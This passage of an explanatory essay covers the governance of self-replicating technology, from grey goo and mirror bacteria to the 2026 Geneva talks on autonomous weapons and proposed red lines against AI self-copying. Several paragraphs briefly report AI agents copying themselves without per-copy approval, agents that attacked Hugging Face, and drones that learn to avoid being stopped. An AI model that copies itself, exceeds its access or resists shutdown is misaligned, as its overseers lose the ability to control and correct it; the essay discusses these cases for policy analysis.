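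In one of Freitas's scenarios, defenders have very little time to stop airborne machines the size of fine dust that take their carbon from the air and their energy from sunlight. Instruments could detect the machines when they blocked 1 per cent of the sunlight, and three and a half hours later the machines would block all of it. With much better dust monitors, the alarm could come about 14 hours before darkness. Freitas proposes a fleet of tiny robots, launched from a million places, that would drag nets through the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. Even if the fleet took off at the first alarm, the sky would go dark before it finished its first sweep. Freitas expects the defenders to catch up afterwards, because the machines would shade one another and stop multiplying exponentially. He also thinks it would be very difficult to build such a machine almost entirely from the four elements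 that air and water vapour supply.

In a deliberate attack, the machines might also multiply quietly at first, then stop copying themselves and start killing, so defenders would have to find them while they were still multiplying. Freitas imagines about 10^21 microscopic monitors protecting all plants and animals by inspecting every cell once a year. Finney replied that this would be among the most sophisticated technology imaginable, whereas the attacking machines in the paper are less efficient than grass. If the attacking machines are so much easier to build, somebody will probably have them before the monitors exist.

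Finney's best point is that detecting the machines does not stop them. Somebody has to watch for them, realise that a warm patch is not a forest fire, and have a defence ready. OpenAI, for example, took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. With Drexler's doubling time, a three-hour delay would leave defenders facing about 1,800 times as many machines.

Freitas recommended constant infrared surveillance from satellites, a long research programme on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves outside a computer simulation. The moratorium would depend on everyone obeying it rather than on detecting the machines' heat.

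### The argument over stopping the research

Freitas was responding to an April 2000 essay in *Wired* magazine by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research in biotechnology, nanotechnology and computing. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, credits the essay with introducing many campaign groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of them, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. Joy also distrusted the idea of a defensive shield made of tiny machines, because it might attack living things by mistake, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body.

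Freitas and Merkle argue that such a ban would make the world more dangerous. They expect it to fail to stop the research, and to slow down mainly the responsible groups that would otherwise develop defences. A ban could plausibly slow defensive work, since Freitas's nets and monitors need the same technology as the machines they are meant to catch. The claim that a ban would fail is weaker for a machine that nobody yet knows how to build, because a ban is easiest to keep while breaking it would take decades of expensive work.

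### Smalley's objection

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought Drexler's machine was impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a robot arm could not place atoms one at a time wherever its designer wanted. A chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and controlling them all would take several arms, which are themselves made of atoms and would not fit in the space. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which some atoms would bond to the arm and not come off.

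Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position and let them bond, much as ribosomes in living cells do when they assemble proteins. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and make only the kinds of materials found in living things. He argued that if Drexler's machines needed water, they could not build with diamond or silicon, and he asked what chemistry they would use if they did not. Drexler said they would use mechanical positioning, without enzymes or water. Smalley did not believe this would work for more than a few reactions.

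Neither man convinced the other, and no experiment has settled the question. Bacteria copy themselves, so self-replication at a microscopic scale is physically possible. But bacteria need particular food and conditions, and grey goo would have to outcompete them almost everywhere. If Smalley was right, the diamond machines in Freitas's paper cannot exist, and any danger would come from something much more like a living organism.

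### Factories that cannot escape

In 2004 Drexler himself gave another reason to worry less about accidents. He and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that building products molecule by molecule doesn't require machines that roam and copy themselves. A desktop factory could hold many tiny machines, each fixed in place and doing one job, with conveyors to carry parts between them. People would supply purified chemicals, power and instructions. The factory could make the parts for a second factory, so production could still double repeatedly, but only while people kept supplying these inputs.

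A machine that lived in the wild would also have to find food, digest it, move around and carry all its own instructions. These abilities would make it more complicated and less efficient without improving its products, so a manufacturer would have no reason to include them and would be very unlikely to do so by accident. Even EATR, which only had to gather its own fuel, required a deliberate project. Freitas wrote in 2000 that machines able to eat the biosphere would almost certainly require a long, focused effort.

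The Institute of Physics, which published the paper, announced it under the title *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), but conceded in the announcement that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" from the serious concerns about advanced nanotechnology and complained that the fear had drawn attention away from issues including competition between states.

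The argument doesn't apply to someone who wants to build grey goo. Few people would, since it would consume their own country along with everyone else's. The exceptions are people who want everyone dead and governments that are too confident they could shut the machines down. Designers could make misuse harder by broadcasting the instructions from a central transmitter instead of storing them in the machines, as Ralph Merkle proposed. The machines would then stop copying themselves when the broadcast stopped. This wouldn't stop an attacker who could design his own machines, because he could store the instructions in them.

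In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology for the British government. Prince Charles had earlier urged the Royal Society to consider the technology's risks. The report found that self-replicating machines were too far off to concern regulators, and gave much more attention to whether ordinary nanoparticles might harm people who breathe them in.

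More than twenty years later, nobody has built a machine like Drexler's. Physicists can move single atoms with the tip of a microscope, and chemists have made molecules that work like very simple robot arms. Researchers at New York University have made small DNA structures that serve as templates for copies of themselves, but people have to supply prepared strands of DNA and control the conditions for each round of copying. None of these structures can use living matter as raw material.

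### Mirror bacteria

Biologists are more worried about a self-copying threat made of living matter. Many biological molecules can be left-handed or right-handed, and all known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warns that bacteria with the opposite handedness might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Such bacteria could live on nutrients that have no handedness, so they would not need the universal digestion that makes grey goo so hard to build. Nobody can make them yet, and the paper's 38 scientists think it will take at least another decade. They recommend that no one create mirror organisms, that funders refuse to support attempts, and that governments prevent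 the production of a complete mirror genome or set of proteins, while research on individual mirror molecules for medicines continues. Like Finney, they doubt that detection would be enough, because nobody could deploy antibiotics or resistant crops across whole ecosystems. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urges the United States to start early on laws and treaties, and to treat countermeasures as a limited fallback. The first step would be to seek joint restraint with other scientific powers, especially China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of the report. In October 2026 The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* also called for companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that some researchers question calling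 for a moratorium so long before anyone has shown that such an organism is possible.

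## What states, companies and scientists have agreed to restrict

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and none forbids AI systems or machines from copying themselves. Governments came closest to a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2026. In September, the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted elements for a possible agreement, and in November the convention's members had to decide whether to start turning them into law.

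### What the expert group adopted

The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the result a week after the adoption, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript. The elements are:

- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems, based on what a system can do;
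- an affirmation that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, with the prohibitions that follow from it;
- a requirement for control and human judgement, with measures to put it into practice;
- measures to reduce risk during a weapon's life, on the principle that people must be able to understand its use and likely effects;
- measures on responsibility, including the principle that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

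The elements are not binding. Turkey joined the consensus only after stating for the record that they create no new obligations and should not serve as a step towards a treaty. But the elements do give states a common description of an autonomous weapon, after more than a decade of argument about what one is.

### What the last day removed

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a *Washington Post* account of the final session, based on documents and three people familiar with it. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers had left. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions, but Human Rights Watch also blames the two countries for weakening the text. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had made important changes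 at the last minute.

These are the main provisions that did not survive:

| Provision | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| Predictability and reliability | Required weapons to behave as their users expect |
| Traceability and explainability | Let investigators reconstruct why a weapon chose its target |
| Ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit | Ruled out unpredictable weapons explicitly |
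| Human review of certain targets found by AI | Made a person check them before the strike |
| Human authorisation of major changes to the mission or targets | Stopped a weapon from widening its own task |
| Legal review after modification | Made states examine a weapon again after changing it |
| Ethical considerations | Added a standard beyond the law |

Press accounts link Russia and the United States to the cuts in provisions on predictability, reliability, human review and ethics. It is less clear who objected to the provisions on changing the mission or modifying the weapon. The American delegate said afterwards that the group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modified systems.

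Human Rights Watch adds that the final version no longer covers design and development, and refers to humanitarian law instead of international law in general. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so the narrower wording leaves out police use of force, which falls under human rights law.

Humanitarian law already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, so the cuts do not make an unpredictable weapon legal. They mostly removed guidance on how to comply, which an engineer or a commander would need more than another statement that the law applies.

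### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda that day by objecting to observers, including the European Union, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Delegates then had to continue in informal meetings.

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the decision began the week as a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed the proposal, and about a dozen states wanted a one-year deadline.

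1. By Thursday evening, the important words were all in brackets, the mark of disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
2. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain.
3. During the night this became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states would have negotiated an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open.
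5. By 3.30 a.m., after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral. But other reports match his account of the outcome and of Russia's role. According to Antena 3's Romanian report *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats told *The Guardian* that the Russians had obstructed the talks in bad faith, whereas the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept.

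Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. That is fair compared with 2021, when the previous Review Conference agreed only to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures over ten days of meetings, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The new mandate specifies a single instrument and a date. But the conference postponed its main decision, which is whether the instrument should be voluntary, and any of the 128 members can still insist on that in 2028.

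### What the governments want

Russia argues that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Russia accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. A state could then count programming a drone before launch as control, and other states would have no agreed standard for objecting.

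The United States prefers to work out how existing law applies, and wants states to voluntarily exchange information about how they comply. In November it proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). It had offered a voluntary code of conduct in 2021, which won little support. It has also become warier of international rules on military AI in general. It voted against a UN resolution on the subject after supporting a similar one in 2024, saying the text risked "starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

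China's position is less clear. Its delegate supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, which commits China to very little. *The Guardian* counted China among the states that support a new protocol or are open to one. In 2021, Human Rights Watch listed it among 40 countries calling for new law, though China wanted that law to cover only the use of the weapons. A ban on use alone would let China develop and stockpile them.

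Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the negotiations. Austria wants common rules because it fears that each country will otherwise interpret the law in its own way. New Zealand argues that a binding instrument would last longer and strengthen compliance. Brazil accepts that the September text has serious gaps but thinks negotiators can fill them. Panama was frustrated with continued discussion and proposed limiting the group's meetings to five days if the new mandate only repeated the old one.

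The best objection to their plan came from Singapore, whose delegate said a treaty could hardly be effective if the states that build autonomous weapons stayed out of it. Supporters of a treaty point to landmines and cluster munitions, which states banned through treaties negotiated outside the CCW after talks there had failed. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave it because they wanted mines on their borders.

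### What the Red Cross would add

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants two rules that were missing even before the last-minute cuts. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile describes people. The ICRC can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not endanger civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, criminals or armed groups would acquire the weapons.

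The other rule would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The paper's example is a civilian bus that carries troops and then returns to ordinary service. The bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but a weapon programmed to find it might strike when it is carrying civilians again. A tank remains a military object regardless of who last used it. This rule would allow the Harpy to attack a military radar but would forbid a drone from searching for petrol stations, as the drone in Zaporizhzhia apparently did.

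The Red Cross also objects on moral grounds to an algorithm making life-and-death decisions. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told KPBS that better technology cannot solve this problem. Her objection would apply even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, so it holds even if Russia is right that the weapons could spare civilians.

### Britain, France and Germany

Press reports conflict on whether the three largest European military powers supported a new binding law on autonomous weapons. According to Antena 3's summary of *The Guardian*, all three opposed one and preferred a voluntary agreement, but the same article lists European and NATO states among those supporting a new protocol or open to one. Pravda.ru, which has a poor reputation for accuracy, listed France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted binding controls in *UN CCW Talks on Autonomous Weapons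 Stall Over Binding Treaty Opposition*. Head Topics' German-language digest, *UN-Verhandlungen über autonome Waffen*, reports that they want to ban weapons that operate outside human control and regulate the rest.

France, Germany and Britain neither rejected nor demanded binding law in their own statements in September, which did not fully match any of these accounts. France said it could accept a mandate to negotiate an instrument but would work with others on a compromise. Germany hoped for a "meaningful instrument", and Britain wanted a mandate with broad support.

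Some of the confusion is probably about timing. Several years ago, France and Germany led a group that opposed a binding treaty and wanted a political declaration, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer Robots’*. By November 2026, France was promoting a mix of binding and voluntary provisions. A reporter could describe that as support for binding law or as resistance to a fully binding treaty. There is less evidence about Britain, but it seems to have cared more about keeping the major powers in the talks than about the legal form of any agreement.

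Counts of the treaty's supporters vary for a similar reason. A state can vote for a General Assembly resolution without being ready to negotiate a treaty immediately. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of starting negotiations, 70 of them CCW members. UNN's *The United States, Russia and Israel blocked restrictions on “killer robots”* gives about 100 in favour of legal restrictions, and the German digest mentions 163 that had called for an agreement in the UN General Assembly.

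### The dangers that negotiators had in mind

The September elements address the dangers that a weapon will kill people whom the law protects, that it will do something its users did not expect, and that nobody will be responsible afterwards. They apply fairly well to the Patriot shootdowns and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, but not to all the harm that drones do. According to a UN figure that KPBS cites, drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, with people still in control, so even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered most of those attacks.

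The negotiators paid much less attention to loss of control. The December 2025 draft's provisions for an off switch and against weapons changing their own missions could both help with a malfunctioning drone. But an off switch works only if the machine does not interfere with it, and the draft did not address systems that learn in training to avoid being stopped, like the drone in Colonel Tucker Hamilton's story.

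The ban on changing the mission came closest to covering such a system. France and Norway both listed limits of this kind among the final text's omissions. In den Bosch's summary of the elements does not mention resistance to shutdown or self-copying. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Norway did not mention them either when they expressed regret about lost provisions.

This is a reasonable choice for a weapons treaty. Delegates were trying to regulate drones that armies already fly, and nobody has shown them a weapon that resists being switched off. The elements would also not have covered the Hugging Face agents, because those agents were not weapons. But the elements leave a gap. If an army put an AI agent in charge of its drones, the elements would cover an unlawful strike by a drone, but not the agent's attempts to keep its access to the drones.

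### China's "unacceptable" weapons

China had once proposed a definition much closer to the fears of AI safety researchers. In a 2018 position paper for the expert group, it gave autonomous weapons five basic characteristics, and in 2022 it used them to describe the weapons it considered "unacceptable":

- the weapon is lethal;
- no person intervenes at any stage of its task;
- nobody can terminate it once it has started;
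- it kills regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

Critics reply that nobody builds such weapons, because no general wants a weapon that he cannot stop and that attacks whatever it finds, including his own troops. A state could therefore sign a ban on them and keep developing all of its autonomous weapons.

The drones that Ukraine reportedly tested near Chasiv Yar show how narrow China's definition is. By the manufacturer's account, they met the first four conditions, but he did not claim that they learned during the flight. If a weapon must meet all five conditions, China's ban would not have covered these drones.

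China called an autonomous weapon "acceptable" if people could suspend it at any time and it complied with humanitarian law. A drone without a radio is not "acceptable" by this definition because nobody can suspend it after launch, but it does not meet China's definition of "unacceptable" either unless it also evolves. Jamming is pushing both armies in Ukraine towards such drones.

The definition also limits the ban to weapons that lack an off switch and learn in unexpected ways. A useful rule would instead require an off switch and limit learning in every autonomous weapon. In September, China joined the consensus on a working characterisation that includes neither condition.

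### The Pentagon's own rule

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most new ones before development begins and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need, and some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles.

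The directive also requires military AI to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, one of which is that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. This does more to prevent a loss of control than China's definition, but both rely on the off switch working.

The directive's future is uncertain. The Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026), citing *The Washington Post* in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, writes that Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update it within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September, when the 90 days were over or nearly over. According to the same article, several provisions cut in Geneva resembled parts of the 2023 directive. American diplomats may have been reluctant to accept internationally what their own government was about to revise, though none has said so publicly. Other states have good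 reason to want a treaty, because a government can change its own directive whenever it likes.

### Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to impose a stricter limit by contract. Its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, allowed many military uses of Claude but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes and set a deadline of 27 February 2026.

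Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement the day before. He argued that today's AI models are not reliable enough to run weapons without a person, and that doing so would endanger American troops and civilians. He conceded that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and did not reject them in principle. His objection, unlike the Red Cross's, would therefore weaken as the models improved.

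Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. The objection to company control is serious because elected governments, unlike software suppliers, answer to voters for how they fight, and a commander cannot easily plan around a product whose maker may object. But if the department did not want to use Claude in such weapons, the exclusion would hardly have constrained it. Department policy permits autonomous weapons after review, so Anthropic's terms were stricter than American rules.

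When the deadline passed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The government had previously used such labels only for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law. The rulings left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies while the cases continued.

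OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. According to the passages it published, the military may not use OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. This restriction is weaker than Anthropic's similar-sounding exclusion because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every attack. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes to the directive would not weaken the restriction.

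Anthropic's exclusion also did not cover the most common military use of AI. IANS cites a *Washington Post* report that American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. People still made the final decisions, at least formally, so this was not a fully autonomous weapon. That pace averages about one target every 86 seconds, and the exclusion set no minimum time for reviewing each one.

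### Proposed bans on AI that copies itself

Scientists have gone further than governments on self-replication. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. One red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and another is that no system should unduly increase its own power. The group wanted governments to register large models, and developers to show that their systems would not cross the red lines.

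The words "be able to" make this a ban on a capability, so a model can violate it even if it has never copied itself without being asked. Palisade's experiment with Qwen3.6-27B suggests that some models already do. The researchers approved the first copy and prepared the target machines, but nobody helped the model install itself or approved each later copy. Anyone can download this model, so a ban would now come too late for it.

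"Explicit approval" is difficult to define too. The agents in the Shanghai experiments had orders to keep a service running but no orders to copy themselves. A company whose software adds servers on a busy day has approved copying in general but not each copy. A workable rule would probably have to limit the number of copies and specify which computers they may use. It would then catch runaway copying without forbidding ordinary cloud computing.

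The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The call left the choice of red lines to governments, but its organisers suggested some, including bans on lethal autonomous weapons, on AI that replicates without human authorisation and on systems that nobody can shut down. About five weeks before the deadline, the Geneva conference could not commit to binding rules on lethal autonomous weapons, although diplomats had discussed them longer than anything else on the list.

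### The Foresight guidelines

People worried about grey goo wrote detailed rules for self-copying machines long before anyone proposed such rules for AI. The Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler co-founded, drew up guidelines on molecular nanotechnology after a workshop in 1999 and revised them several times. Their central principle is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

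The guidelines also suggest ways to achieve this. A machine could depend on an artificial fuel or a "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, or on broadcast instructions of the kind Ralph Merkle proposed. The guidelines say designers should encrypt the machine's blueprint so that any copying error turns it into nonsense, which would prevent the machines from evolving. They also say replicating systems should keep records that let people trace where each one came from.

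These guidelines are voluntary, and nobody has built a machine that would test them. Their main idea, that a replicator should depend on something its makers can withhold, also applies well to software. A Claude or GPT agent that copies its own program still depends on a model that runs only on the company's servers, and the company can cut off access. Publishing a model's weights removes that dependence, so an AI rule modelled on the guidelines would mainly govern which models companies may publish.

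### What existing law already covers

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule on AI self-replication. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its preamble mentions models that copy themselves. Developers must therefore consider self-replication, but the Act does not forbid it, and it exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report certain incidents, including a loss of control that injures or kills someone. Companies' own safety policies are voluntary, and some companies have dropped replication from the thresholds that can hold back a model.

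Ordinary criminal law covers break-ins. An American court convicted Robert Morris in 1990 under a computer-crime law for releasing his worm, and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000. The same law would apply to someone who released an agent like Palisade's to break into other people's machines. It is much less useful against an agent that rents computers with legally earned money, because renting a computer and copying a file are not crimes. Punishing the person who released the agent would also not remove its copies.

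A binding treaty bans weapons that reproduce if they are alive. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop or stockpile biological agents for hostile purposes, whatever their origin, so a mirror bacterium made as a weapon would be illegal. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining. The convention's wording would probably not cover a self-copying machine made of diamond or steel, and no other treaty covers one.
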